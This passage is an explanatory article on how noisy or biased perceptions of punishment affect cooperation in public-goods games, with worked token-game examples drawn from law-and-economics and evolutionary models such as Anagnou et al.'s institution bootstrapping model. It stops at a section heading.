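# How noisy perception of sanctions affects cooperation in public-goods games, and why results on noise disagree

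## What are public-goods games, sanctions and noise?

In a public-goods game, a group does best when everyone pays into a common pot, but each member does better by keeping their own money and sharing in what the others pay. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) presents a mathematical model of such a group in which cooperation starts more easily when members misjudge the risk of punishment, some guessing too high and some too low. *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2021) reports an experiment in which random variation in the size of fines made people contribute less.

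Both studies are about punishment and noise, but the noise is in different places. A numerical example of the game helps show why that could matter.

### The game

The usual laboratory version comes from Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. Four strangers sit at computers, and each receives 20 tokens. Without seeing what the others do, each player decides how many tokens to put into a shared project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whether or not they contributed. CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a classroom version with the same numbers, gives the rule as a formula:

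Income = (20 − own contribution) + 0.4 × total contributions

If players either give all 20 tokens or give none, five outcomes are possible.

| Players who contribute | Income of each contributor | Income of each free-rider | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | none present | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | none present | 20 | 80 |

When everyone contributes, each player ends up with 32 tokens. A lone free-rider, who gives nothing but still takes a share, ends up with 44. Withholding 20 tokens gains a player 12 whatever the others do, because the player keeps the 20 and gives up only the 8 that would have come back. Each of the other three players also loses 8, so the group as a whole is 12 tokens poorer.

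Fehr and Gächter state the general condition for this kind of dilemma. Let *a* be the return to each player from one token in the project, and *n* the number of players. The dilemma exists when *a* is below 1, so a player loses by contributing, and *na* is above 1, so the group gains. Here *a* is 0.4 and *na* is 1.6. Players who care only about their own money should all contribute nothing and end with 20 tokens each, when they could have had 32 each if everyone had contributed everything.

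### Sanctions

A sanction is a loss imposed on a player for not contributing, whether by another player, a monitor who checks on the group, or an outside authority. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, each player saw what the others had contributed and could then buy punishment points against any of them. Each point removed a tenth of the target's income from that round. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points against the same person cost 30.

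Darcet and Sornette, in *Quantitative determination of the level of cooperation in the presence of punishment*, describe a later version of the experiment with a simpler price for punishment, in which each token a punisher spends takes three from the target. The other players must spend a total of 4 tokens to wipe out a free-rider's 12-token gain.

The punisher pays those 4 tokens, but the whole group benefits from any better behaviour that results. A player who contributes but leaves the punishing to others therefore earns more than the players who punish, a problem called second-order free-riding. In theory, selfish strangers who will never meet again have no reason to punish anyone, so the threat of punishment is empty. A sanction therefore deters only to the extent that players believe somebody will carry it out.

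Players also have to choose before they know whether they will be punished. They can weigh the 12 tokens against the expected sanction, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which is an expected punishment of $100. In the token game, a 30-token fine imposed one time in five is an expected sanction of 6 tokens. That is less than 12, so a player who cares only about average income free-rides. If the same fine is imposed half the time, the expected sanction is 15 tokens, and the same player contributes.

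As Stigler said, this formula is a first approximation. A certain loss of 15 tokens and a 50% chance of losing 30 have the same expected value, but a cautious player may well fear the second more. The formula also assumes that players know both the probability and the size of the sanction. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the true probability of punishment with much precision, as Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues point out in *On ambiguity in perceptions of risk*.

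### Where noise enters

Take the 30-token fine with an even chance of landing. Random error can get into this arrangement at six points.

1. A player's estimate of the expected sanction. The true figure is 15 tokens, but a player who has never seen a fine guesses 5, and a player whose friend paid one last week guesses 25. The real fine and the real odds stay as they were. This is perception noise, the kind that Anagnou and colleagues put in their model.
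2. The size of the punishment. For the same offence a free-rider pays 10 tokens in one round and 50 in the next. This is size noise, and Salahshour and colleagues built it into their experiment.
3. Whether anyone carries the punishment out. The fine is always 30 tokens, but the authority tosses a fair coin before collecting it, and all the players know about the coin. This is enforcement risk.
4. The record of who contributed. A player puts in 20 tokens, the screen shows zero, and the others fine a contributor by mistake. This is observation noise.
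5. The player's own action. Someone who means to contribute presses the wrong key and gives nothing.
6. The copying of successful strategies. A player looks for somebody to imitate and takes up the habits of a neighbour who in fact earns less.

Perception noise changes how people respond to penalties, but not the penalties themselves. Size noise and enforcement risk make a free-rider's actual losses vary from round to round, even if the average stays the same. Observation noise shifts the loss to someone else, which can undermine a sanction even when its size and frequency are right. Stigler noted that convicting innocent people similarly encourages crime, because obeying the law then offers less protection from punishment.

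In practice, one of these kinds of noise can lead to another. A player who learns about fines from experience, and who has seen one fine of 10 tokens and one of 50, has very little information about the typical fine. Random fines therefore tend to produce scattered estimates. But estimates can also vary widely when the fine never changes, so scattered estimates don't show that fines are random.

### Noise and bias

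In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defined bias as the average of the errors in a set of judgments and noise as their variability. A court is biased if its judges all sentence too harshly and noisy if they give one month, one year and seven years for the same crime, and it can be both.

The average of the squared errors equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. Suppose the true expected sanction is 10 tokens.

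| Estimates of four players | Average error (bias) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 13, 16 | 0 | 22.5, all from noise |
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 3 | 9, all from bias |
| 7, 10, 16, 19 | 3 | 31.5, of which 9 from bias and 22.5 from noise |

The first group's four guesses average exactly 10, the true sanction. But each player acts on their own guess, and two of the four believe the sanction exceeds the 12 tokens they would gain by free-riding. Errors that cancel out in the average can therefore still affect what people do.

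Pooling also works only when the errors are independent. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models panels of judges, such as hiring committees, and calculates how much a larger panel helps. Random error that differs from judge to judge shrinks as the panel grows, but a leaning that the judges share stays. If the judges' individual leanings have a correlation of 0.9, a panel of twelve reduces their effect only about as much as 1.1 independent judges would. Similarly, if players all read the same alarming story about fines, their errors point the same way. The story has biased that group, even if it reached them by chance.

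### Known odds and ambiguity

A player who knows about the coin toss knows the odds, but often players haven't been told the odds, which economists call ambiguity. The term goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, whose 1961 example Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) retell in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on red has a one-third chance of winning, while the chance for a bet on black is between zero and two thirds. People typically prefer to bet on red, even though the middle of the range for black is also one third.

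When the same people are then offered "black or yellow" against "red or yellow", they typically take "black or yellow", which has a known chance of two thirds. No single estimate of the probabilities, even a wrong one, fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. People who choose this way are avoiding the unknown odds themselves.

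*Ambiguity and legal compliance* (Barnum and Nagin, 2021) applies the idea to the chance of getting caught. It represents a person's belief as a spread of possible chances, with the middle as the person's estimate and the width as the ambiguity. In the token game, one player might hear that the chance of a 30-token fine is one half, while another hears only that it is between zero and one, with every value equally likely. Both face an expected sanction of 15 tokens, but only the second faces ambiguity.

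Perception noise is the spread between different people's estimates of the odds, while ambiguity is one person's doubt about their own estimate. They are easy to confuse because people don't know the true odds in either case, but each can occur without the other. Four players can each be sure of a different number, so their perceptions are noisy even though none of them is in doubt. If all four instead answer "about half, but it could be anything", they face ambiguity but their estimates don't differ.

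Many writers use "risk" for known odds and "uncertainty" for unknown ones, terms they take from the economist Frank Knight. Machina and Siniscalchi explain that Knight's own distinction was about whether objective odds are available. He thought that people without objective odds would still form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability. A model with perception noise and no ambiguity makes much the same assumption about its players.

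### How strategies spread

The players described so far calculate what to do. In evolutionary game theory, which supplies many of the models in this field, players only try a strategy, see how others are doing, and copy whoever does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that "evolution" here can often mean cultural rather than biological change.

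The standard tool is the replicator equation:

Rate of change of a strategy's share = its current share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Biologists first used the equation to model natural selection, but *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) proves that it also describes a very large population whose members copy more successful peers. In the token game without sanctions, free-riders always earn 12 tokens more than contributors, whatever the mix of the two, so their share grows until nobody contributes.

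For small populations, modellers often use a probabilistic rule. A player compares payoffs with another player, picked at random, and copies that player with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−γd)), where *d* is the other player's lead in payoff and γ (gamma) sets how strongly that lead affects copying. When γ is 0, the probability is 50 percent regardless of payoffs. When γ is 0.1, a player who trails by 12 tokens copies the other about 77 percent of the time. When γ is 1, a player who trails by the same amount almost always copies the other.

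Whether sanctions deter free-riding depends on how many people punish, because more punishers make punishment more likely. Suppose a large population contains only free-riders and contributors who also punish, and ignore the cost of punishing. Before sanctions, free-riders earn 12 tokens more than contributors. The expected sanction on a free-rider, in tokens, is 40 times the punishers' share of the population. If 20 percent are punishers, the expected sanction is 8 tokens, so free-riders still earn 4 more. People copy them, and punishers disappear. If 40 percent are punishers, the expected sanction rises to 16 tokens, free-riders earn 4 less than contributors, and contributing spreads to everyone.

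This population has two stable outcomes, all free-riders or all contributors, and it returns to either one after a small disturbance. The set of starting mixes that lead to an outcome is its basin of attraction. The basin of free-riding runs from zero to 30 percent punishers, and the basin of contributing covers the rest. At exactly 30 percent the two strategies earn the same, but this balance is unstable, so any small change in the mix moves the population toward one of the two outcomes. *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2025) uses the same kind of unstable point to mark the border between basins in a related model. With a third strategy, such as contributing without punishing, the possible mixes fill a triangle and the border becomes a line across it.

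A group that starts with no punishers is stuck below the threshold, even though all its members would be better off above it. Noise could help such a group, or ruin a cooperative one, in two ways. First, it could move the threshold. If players compared strategies by perceived losses, and all of them overestimated the sanction by half, the threshold would drop from 30 to 20 percent punishers. Second, noise could push the group across an unchanged threshold, which is far easier in a small group. If two players in ten are punishers, the group passes 30 percent when two more switch to punishing by accident. A population of ten thousand with the same share of punishers would need more than a thousand such switches.

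## When does misjudging the chance of punishment change what one agent does?

In the token game, a player who withholds 20 tokens ends up 12 tokens ahead. Suppose that a free-rider who gets caught loses 40 tokens, and that an agent puts the chance of this at *q*. Free-riding then gains the agent 12 tokens and costs 40*q* on average. An agent who cares only about average income contributes if

*q* × 40 > 12, which means *q* > 0.30

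The 0.30 is the break-even probability, the chance of punishment at which free-riding and contributing have the same expected payoff. In general, it equals the gain from free-riding divided by the sanction.

An error in *q* changes what the agent does only if it moves the agent's estimate across this threshold. If the true chance is 0.20, an agent who guesses 0.28 is 40 percent too high but still free-rides, as a well-informed agent would, while an agent who guesses 0.31 contributes.

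The table gives the share of a large population that contributes when beliefs spread evenly around the true chance.

| True chance | No errors | Errors of up to 0.10 | Errors of up to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, accurate agents all free-ride. With the larger errors, beliefs run from 0 to 0.40, and the quarter of agents who believe the chance is above 0.30 contribute. In the second row, accurate agents all contribute, but with the larger errors beliefs run from 0.20 to 0.60, and the quarter below 0.30 free-ride. The same noise therefore raises contributions where enforcement is too weak and lowers them where it is strong enough. It has no effect if the errors are too small to move any belief across the break-even point, or if the true chance is far above that point.

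An agent whose misjudgment changes its choice is always worse off on average, but the effect on the rest of the group is much larger. With a true chance of 0.20, an agent who contributes out of exaggerated fear gives up 12 tokens to avoid an average loss of 8, a net loss of 4, while the other three players gain 24 between them. With a true chance of 0.40, an agent who free-rides by mistake gains 12 tokens but loses an average of 16 to punishment, again a net loss of 4, while the other three lose 24 between them.

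### When agents have different gains

So far every agent gains exactly 12 tokens by withholding. In practice some people feel guilty about free-riding, which makes it worth less to them, and others badly need the money. Let G(*x*) be the share of agents whose gain from withholding is below *x*. If everyone believes that the expected sanction is *x* tokens, those are the agents who contribute. If beliefs differ, and people's errors have nothing to do with their gains, then

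Share contributing = average of G(perceived expected sanction)

Take a population whose gains cluster around 12 tokens.

| Perceived expected sanction | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share contributing, G | 4% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 96% |

The share of contributors rises by 12 percentage points from 4 to 8 tokens and by 34 points from 8 to 12, so the curve is convex (it gets steeper) up to 12 tokens. Above 12 tokens, the next step adds only 12 points, and the curve is concave (it gets flatter).

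Suppose the true expected sanction is 8 tokens, but half the agents believe it is 4 and half believe it is 12, so the average belief is correct. Then 4% of the first half and 50% of the second half contribute, which is 27% overall, compared with 16% if everybody knew the truth. Now suppose the true sanction is 16 tokens, but half the agents believe it is 12 and half believe it is 20. Then 50% of the first half and 96% of the second half contribute, which is 73% overall, compared with 84% if everybody knew the truth.

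This is an example of Jensen's inequality. If a function is convex over the whole range of a varying quantity, its average value is at least as large as its value at the average of that quantity, and if it is concave, its average value is at most as large.

The reason is easiest to see by counting agents. With a true sanction of 8 tokens, 34 percent of the population has a gain between 8 and 12, so those agents would contribute if they overestimated. Half of them do, which adds 17 points. Another 12 percent has a gain between 4 and 8 and would stop contributing if they underestimated. Half of them do, which removes 6 points. Noise helps because more agents are just out of the sanction's reach than just within it. For small errors, this gives an approximation:

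Change in share contributing ≈ ½ × variance of perceived sanctions × slope of the density of gains

The density of gains describes how many agents have gains near each level, and the formula uses its slope at the true sanction. Noise adds contributors if the density is rising there and removes them if it is falling. The original case is extreme because everyone gains 12 tokens, so G jumps from 0 to 100% at that level.

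At 12 tokens, where the curve in the table changes from convex to concave, the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. If half the agents believe the value is 8 and half believe it is 16, the share who contribute stays at 50%. If two thirds believe it is 8 and one third believe it is 20, the average belief is still 12, but only about 43% contribute. If two thirds believe it is 16 and one third believe it is 4, the average is again 12, but about 57% contribute.

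The effect of noise also depends heavily on who makes which error. In the example with a true sanction of 8 tokens, half the population believes the sanction is 4 and half believes it is 12. If the people who believe 12 are exactly those with gains below 12, all of them contribute, and the share is 50%. If they are exactly those with gains above 12, none of them contribute, because even a sanction of 12 tokens would not stop them. The others believe 4, so only those with gains below 4 contribute, which is 4% of the population. Beliefs and gains have the same distributions in both cases, but differ in how they are matched, so we cannot predict the effect of noise from a survey that measures only the average and spread of people's estimates.

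### Uneven enforcement on purpose

If compliance can increase when people hold different beliefs about their chance of punishment, an authority might want to create those differences. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show how to do this without deceiving anyone. In their example, the police can check 50 citizens out of 100. Half the citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. If the police check people at random, everyone faces a 50 percent chance of being checked, and all 50 potential criminals offend. Suppose instead that 50 citizens have brown eyes and 50 have blue, and that eye color is unrelated to criminality. If the police announce that they will check every brown-eyed citizen and no blue-eyed ones, only the 25 blue-eyed potential criminals offend.

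In the general model, too, a citizen offends if the benefit exceeds the chance of being monitored times the penalty. When the distribution of benefits is convex throughout, the police minimize crime by watching one group as closely as possible and ignoring everyone else. When it is concave, they do best by monitoring everyone equally. They never need more than two levels of policing. Eeckhout and colleagues applied the model to Belgian police records of announced and unannounced radar controls covering 6.5 million cars. They estimated that the value of lives saved by a little more enforcement was close to its cost.

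In this model, citizens know their own chance of being checked, and the chances really do differ. That is the main difference from perception noise, though the arithmetic of averages is the same in both cases. The model also involves no bluff, whereas some criminologists had explained crackdowns as a bluff that leaves people overestimating the risk after the police have gone.

*How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking* (Hernández and Neeman, 2022) studies an authority that decides how to divide its enforcement between locations and what to tell people about it. People respond to the average enforcement they expect after hearing the message. Applied to the token game, this gives an upper limit on how many players scattered beliefs can lead to contribute. Suppose the authority has enough resources for an average chance of punishment of 0.20. It could enforce at just over 0.30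 in almost two thirds of groups and not at all in the rest, and tell each group which kind it is. Almost two thirds of players would then contribute. No unbiased spread of beliefs can do better, because if more than two thirds of people believed the chance was above 0.30, the average belief would exceed 0.20. Evenly spread errors led only 25% to contribute, because many of the errors left people's beliefs below 0.30 or raised them further above it than necessary.

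### Becker's case for rare, heavy punishment

An authority can also change the sanction itself. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Becker assumes that a person offends if the expected utility of doing so is higher than that of spending the time and resources on something else. For someone who cares only about average income, this choice depends on the probability of conviction times the fine, so an authority can halve the probability and double the fine without changing that person's behavior.

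Raising the probability of punishment costs more than raising the fine, because catching people takes police, judges and juries, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. Becker concluded that if offenders are neutral toward risk, society should push the probability close to zero and raise the fine until the product of the two deters the right number of offenses. The argument is even stronger if offenders dislike risk, but it fails if they enjoy it. Becker thought that many did, because the evidence suggested that they responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment.

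*The Theory of Optimal Law Enforcement* (Garoupa, 1997) surveys later research and notes that much of the recent work tried to show why Becker's result might not hold. One reason is that people may not know the probability of punishment.

### What Bebchuk and Kaplow showed

Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992), in *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*, doubted that many people know whether they have a 2.74 percent chance of a ticket for double-parking or a 0.89 percent chance of one for speeding. They kept the rest of Becker's argument but assumed that people's estimates of the chance of being caught are noisy but correct on average.

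Their example is an act that does 10 units of harm. The ideal expected sanction is also 10, because people will then commit the act only if it is worth more to them than the harm it does. An authority could achieve this with a 2 percent chance of a 500-unit sanction or a 10 percent chance of a 100-unit sanction. Suppose half the population overestimates the chance by one percentage point and half underestimates it by one point.

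| Policy | True expected sanction | Perceived by those who guess low | Perceived by those who guess high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of 500 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 10% chance of 100 | 10 | 9 | 11 |

Under the first policy, some people commit the act for a benefit of 6, which is less than the harm it does, and others pass up a benefit of 14. These mistakes are much smaller under the second policy. If reducing them is worth more than the cost of catching people five times as often, the authority should choose the lower sanction.

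In the formal model, the benefits people get from the act are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The government chooses a probability *p* and a sanction *s* to maximize total benefits minus harm and enforcement costs. Each person sees either *p* + *e* or *p* − *e*, with equal odds, and so perceives an expected sanction of

*ps* × (1 ± *e*/*p*)

If the government raises *p* and lowers *s* so that *ps* stays the same, the two perceptions move closer together whenever the relative error, *e*/*p*, falls. In the example, an error of 1 percentage point at a 2 percent probability is relatively as large as an error of 5 points at 10 percent, so people could be wrong by almost 5 points under the second policy and it would still produce better behavior. Bebchuk and Kaplow prove that if people make no errors, Becker is right and the sanction should be as high as possible. When people do make errors, a lower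 sanction may be best, provided that the relative error shrinks as enforcement becomes more frequent and that more frequent enforcement is not too expensive.

In the model, noise neither raises nor lowers the amount of crime, as long as both perceptions stay between 0 and 1. Benefits are evenly spread, which makes G a straight line, so exactly as many people wrongly offend as wrongly hold back. Noise does harm because the wrong people offend, and with evenly spread benefits this harm grows with the square of the error. Missing the ideal sanction by 5 units is therefore 25 times as harmful as missing it by 1.

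Public-goods games have no counterpart to an offense whose gain to the offender exceeds the harm to others, since withholding gains a player 12 tokens and always costs the others 24. But punishing less often and more severely, as in Becker's trade, still makes perception noise larger, and this changes how many people contribute. Suppose each player gains 12 tokens by withholding and has enough savings to pay a 400-token sanction. Half the players overestimate the chance of the sanction by 2 percentage points, and half underestimate it by the same amount.

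| Policy | True expected sanction | Perceived expected sanction | Share contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of 40 | 16 | 15.2 or 16.8 | 100% |
| 4% chance of 400 | 16 | 8 or 24 | 50% |
| 20% chance of 40 | 8 | 7.2 or 8.8 | 0% |
| 2% chance of 400 | 8 | 0 or 16 | 50% |

Switching to rare, heavy sanctions makes half the contributors stop contributing when enforcement is strong enough, but makes half the population start contributing when it is too weak. If people instead always misjudged the chance of punishment by 20 percent of its true value, the switch would make no difference, because 32 or 48 percent of 40 tokens is the same as 3.2 or 4.8 percent of 400.

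Bebchuk and Kaplow found it plausible that relative errors are larger when punishment is rare, but called for evidence. Some comes from a survey by Kleck and colleagues that Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020) cite in *Optimal law enforcement with sophisticated and naïve offenders*. On average, respondents put the chance of arrest for burglary at 37.9 percent, more than two and a half times the actual rate of 14.2 percent. For murder they said 51.9 percent, a little over half the actual rate of 90.2 percent. This fits the assumption only loosely, because it covers just two crimes and average answers measure bias, while Bebchuk and Kaplow's condition concerns the scatter around the average.

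### Later theory

In a companion paper, *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals* (1992), Bebchuk and Kaplow study people who actually differ in how easy they are to catch. If the authority can't tell them apart before it starts investigating, less than maximal sanctions may again be best, even though nobody misjudges the chance of being caught.

An authority could correct harmful misperceptions by publishing the chance of being caught. According to Buechel and colleagues, Garoupa found in a 1999 model with noisy but unbiased beliefs that telling people the truth always improves welfare. In their own model it doesn't always do so, because some beliefs are biased. Some offenders know the true chance of being caught, while others, whom they call naïve, stick to a fixed guess unless the authority reveals the truth. When many offenders are naïve, the authority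 may do best to enforce very little and keep quiet about it, relying on their exaggerated fears. When few are naïve, it tends to do better by enforcing heavily and saying so. Setting the maximum fine can also reduce welfare, since a naïve offender who overestimates the chance of a huge fine may give up an act whose benefits outweigh its harm.

Wagner (2021), in *Optimal deterrence under misperception of the probability of apprehension*, considers people who also misjudge the size of the sanction. In the token game, the expected sanction a person perceives is the product of the two guesses. Suppose the true chance is 0.20 and the true sanction is 40 tokens, and people guess 0.10 or 0.30 for the chance and 30 or 50 for the sanction, each equally often. If the errors are unrelated, the four possible products are 3, 5, 9 and 15. They average 8, which is correct, and a quarter of people contribute.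 If the same people overestimate both, the only products are 3 and 15. Half the population then contributes, but the average perceived expected sanction is 9, which is too high even though neither guess is biased on its own.

### Learning, risk and other players

The threshold rule takes beliefs as given. Miceli, Segerson and Earnhart (2022) point out in *The Role of Experience in Deterring Crime* that the standard model predicts a constant crime rate as long as the probability and the sanction stay the same. But people revise their beliefs when they get caught or get away with a crime.

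Contributors don't get this experience. In a 2018 model that Buechel and colleagues summarize, D'Antoni assumes that only people who break the rule find out the true chance of punishment. People who underestimate it are more likely to break the rule and correct their mistake, while those who overestimate it comply and go on overestimating. As a result, beliefs that start out unbiased become too high on average.

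This kind of learning favors cooperation in the cases in the first table. With a true chance of 0.20 and errors of up to 0.20, the 75% who free-ride learn the true chance and keep free-riding. The 25% who contribute never learn it, so the average belief rises from 0.20 to about 0.24. With a true chance of 0.40, the 25% who free-ride learn that punishment is more likely than they thought and start contributing. Noise therefore still increases contributions when enforcement is weak, but no longer reduces them when enforcement is strong. This assumes that contributors learn nothing from the punishment of others, which is doubtful in a small group where everyone can see the fines.

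An agent who is unsure of the chance of punishment may free-ride to learn what it is, even when contributing pays more on average in the current round. D'Antoni, Lehrer and colleagues (2024) study agents who can learn an action's payoff by trying it, in *Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration*. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of a 40-token sanction is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.60. The average is 0.35, so the agent should contribute under the threshold rule. Free-riding for one round would cost 2 tokens on average. But if that round revealed the true chance, there is a 50% probability the agent would learn that free-riding pays 8 tokens more than contributing in every later round. That information is worth 4 tokens on average in the next round alone, so a patient agent free-rides once to get it.

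The break-even point depends on the agent's attitude to risk. It is below 0.30 for an agent who dislikes gambling with 40 tokens and above 0.30 for one who enjoys it. The calculations also assume that the true chance of punishment stays the same however many agents contribute, but in a group where contributors do the punishing, each new contributor makes punishment more likely for everyone else.

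## Can misperceived punishment help a group start cooperating?

A group whose members do the punishing themselves can get stuck in free-riding, like the population in the earlier example that needed 30 percent punishers. Anagnou and colleagues ask whether mistaken ideas about punishment help such a group start cooperating.

### The bootstrapping problem

The model grew out of field research by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, some for as long as 1,000 years. Ostrom found that such arrangements last longer when the people who use a resource also make and enforce the rules. Enforcement can take almost no extra effort. Where farmers take turns with irrigation water, the farmer whose turn is ending wants to continue and the next one wants to start early, so they watch each other. Usually, though,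 someone has to spend time and effort checking on people.

Powers, Ekárt and Lewis (2018), in *Modelling Enduring Institutions*, worked out when self-interested people would take on the job of monitoring. In their first model, each member chooses whether to pay a separate tax to fund monitors. Members free-ride on this tax too (second-order free-riding), so nobody monitors and nobody contributes. In their second model, the group sets aside a fixed share of the common pool for monitors. If most members contribute, this share can pay for enough monitoring to keep them contributing.

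The second arrangement works once it is running, but it has no way to start, because the pool has no money for monitors until people contribute, and contributing doesn't pay until someone monitors. Powers and colleagues concluded that the first monitors would have to work for free. They suggested that a new group should begin by setting aside a large share of the pool for monitors, and that it could later repay those who had monitored at a loss. But agents who only copy whatever pays best at the moment would not volunteer in the hope of being repaid.

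Anagnou and colleagues call this the institution bootstrapping problem. People have proposed other solutions, such as a strong leader or a sudden arrival of cooperators from elsewhere. The 2025 model keeps the short-sighted agents and changes how they perceive punishment.

### The payoffs

Agents follow one of three strategies. Free-riders take a share of the pool and put nothing in. Contributors put in one unit. Monitors put in one unit as well, and also check on other agents and punish free-riders. Their payoffs are:

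- Free-rider: share of the pool − expected cost of punishment
- Contributor: share of the pool − cost of contributing
- Monitor: share of the pool − cost of contributing + monitor's pay − cost of checking

In the formulas below, N is the number of agents, N_c is the number who contribute (including monitors), and N_m is the number of monitors.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | (1 − β) × α × N_c / N | 0.8 × fraction of agents who put in |
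| Cost of contributing | α | 1 |
| Monitor's pay | α × β × N_c / N_m | 0.2 × N_c / N_m |
| Cost of checking | p × δ | 0.5 |
| Expected cost of free-riding | p × (N_m / N) × s | 5 × fraction of monitors |

The values are for a group of 20 agents. Each contribution is α = 1, a share β = 0.2 of the pool is set aside for monitors, each monitor makes *p* = 5 checks at a cost of δ = 0.1 each, and punishment costs a free-rider *s* = 1.

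Everyone gets the same share of the pool, so the pool doesn't affect which strategy does best. Contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1, and free-riding lowers it by 5 times the fraction of monitors, so contributors do better only if monitors make up more than 20 percent of the group. In a group of 20, that takes at least five monitors, since with four the two strategies do equally well.

Monitors do better than ordinary contributors as long as their pay is above 0.5, which is true while they make up less than 40 percent of the agents who contribute. If everyone contributes, the number of monitors therefore settles at 8 out of 20. Free-riding then costs 2 units, twice as much as contributing, so a lone free-rider does badly and no one imitates it.

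Monitors can cover their costs only if they make up at most 40 percent of contributors, so supporting monitors at 20 percent of the whole group requires at least half the group to contribute. A group can start cooperating with fewer contributors, but only if some monitors temporarily work at a loss. For example, in a group with no ordinary contributors, each monitor gets back just 0.2 for checks that cost 0.5. Monitoring then costs 1.3 in total, so it beats free-riding only when monitors exceed 26 percent of the group.

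Anagnou and colleagues map how every possible mix of the three strategies changes over time. With the settings above, most mixes lead to cooperation, but those made up almost entirely of free-riders return to all free-riding. When each check costs 0.5, monitoring is worthwhile only while monitors make up less than 8 percent of contributors. That is too few to deter anyone, and almost every mix ends in free-riding.

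### Two problems with the numbers

The expected cost of free-riding is meant to be a probability multiplied by a penalty, but with *p* = 5, the probability term exceeds 1 when more than a fifth of the group monitors and reaches 5 when everyone does.

Powers and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no agent is checked twice, so the formula holds only up to a probability of 1. Under that rule, the 2025 settings would never give cooperators a higher payoff than free-riders, because even a free-rider who was certain to be caught would lose only 1 unit, the same amount a contributor gives up. The results make sense only if several monitors can punish the same free-rider, so that 5 times the fraction of monitors is the average number of punishments.

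The payoffs also give the group no benefit from cooperating. Powers and colleagues assume that a contribution costs the agent less than it adds to the pool, but in the 2025 settings both are 1. The group therefore gets back what it contributes, minus the cost of monitoring. When all 20 agents contribute and 8 of them monitor, each ends up with −0.2, compared with 0 if they all free-ride.

With the model's published numbers, the group is worse off after crossing the threshold where contributing becomes worthwhile. This is easy to fix. If each unit contributed became 1.6 units, as in the token game, everyone would end up with 0.28 under full cooperation, and contributing would still become worthwhile once 20 percent of the group were monitors. So the model can still show how misperception moves the threshold.

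### When everyone makes the same mistake

The simplest change is a bias that all agents share. Anagnou and colleagues multiply the expected cost of free-riding by 1.5 or by 0.75, which moves the thresholds as follows.

| Perceived cost of free-riding | Monitors needed for contributing to beat free-riding | Monitors needed if there are no ordinary contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% | 26% |
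| 1.5 times too high | 13.3% | 17.3% |
| 0.75 of the true cost | 26.7% | 34.7% |

Their maps change accordingly. The region that leads to free-riding shrinks when agents overestimate punishment and grows when they underestimate it.

Anagnou and colleagues cite evidence that people overestimate unlikely punishments, which they attribute to loss aversion, and that people overestimate rare but vivid dangers, such as after sensational news coverage. They suggest that this overestimation could explain why public punishments and moral panics make people conform. Strictly, loss aversion means that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, not that they seem more likely, but in this model either would multiply the perceived penalty for free-riding. Anagnou and colleagues accept that the evidence on how people perceive probabilities is too complicated to support a general tendency to overestimate.

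They therefore also try a more detailed description of how people distort probabilities, the Prelec function:

Perceived probability = e^(−ζ(−ln *p*)^λ)

Here *p* is the true probability, not the number of checks. ζ (zeta) sets the height of the curve and is usually 1, while λ (lambda) sets its shape. If λ is below 1, people exaggerate small probabilities and play down large ones, so the curve looks like a reversed S. If λ is above 1, they do the opposite. Anagnou and colleagues use λ values of 0.8 and 1.2.

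| True probability | Perceived, λ = 0.8 | Perceived, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 2% |
| 20% | 23% | 17% |
| 60% | 56% | 64% |
| 90% | 85% | 94% |

With λ = 0.8 cooperation started from more mixes, and with λ = 1.2 it started from fewer. Anagnou and colleagues don't say which quantity they put into the formula. If it is the fraction of monitors, contributing becomes worthwhile at 16.3 percent monitors with λ = 0.8 and at 22.6 percent with λ = 1.2, which fits the reported results. It can't always be 5 times that fraction, because the formula works only for values up to 1.

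On this reading, exaggerating small probabilities helps a group start cooperating and does almost no harm afterwards. Perceived and true probabilities match at about 37 percent, and a fully cooperative group is close to that point. In such a group, 40 percent of agents are monitors, which seems like 39 percent when λ = 0.8.

Whether this would help real groups depends on which curve people follow. According to research cited by Anagnou and colleagues, the curve differs between people and between tasks, such as aiming a movement and choosing between gambles. These experiments tested people on their own, and people behave differently when they think they are playing against a human rather than a computer.

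### When agents make different mistakes

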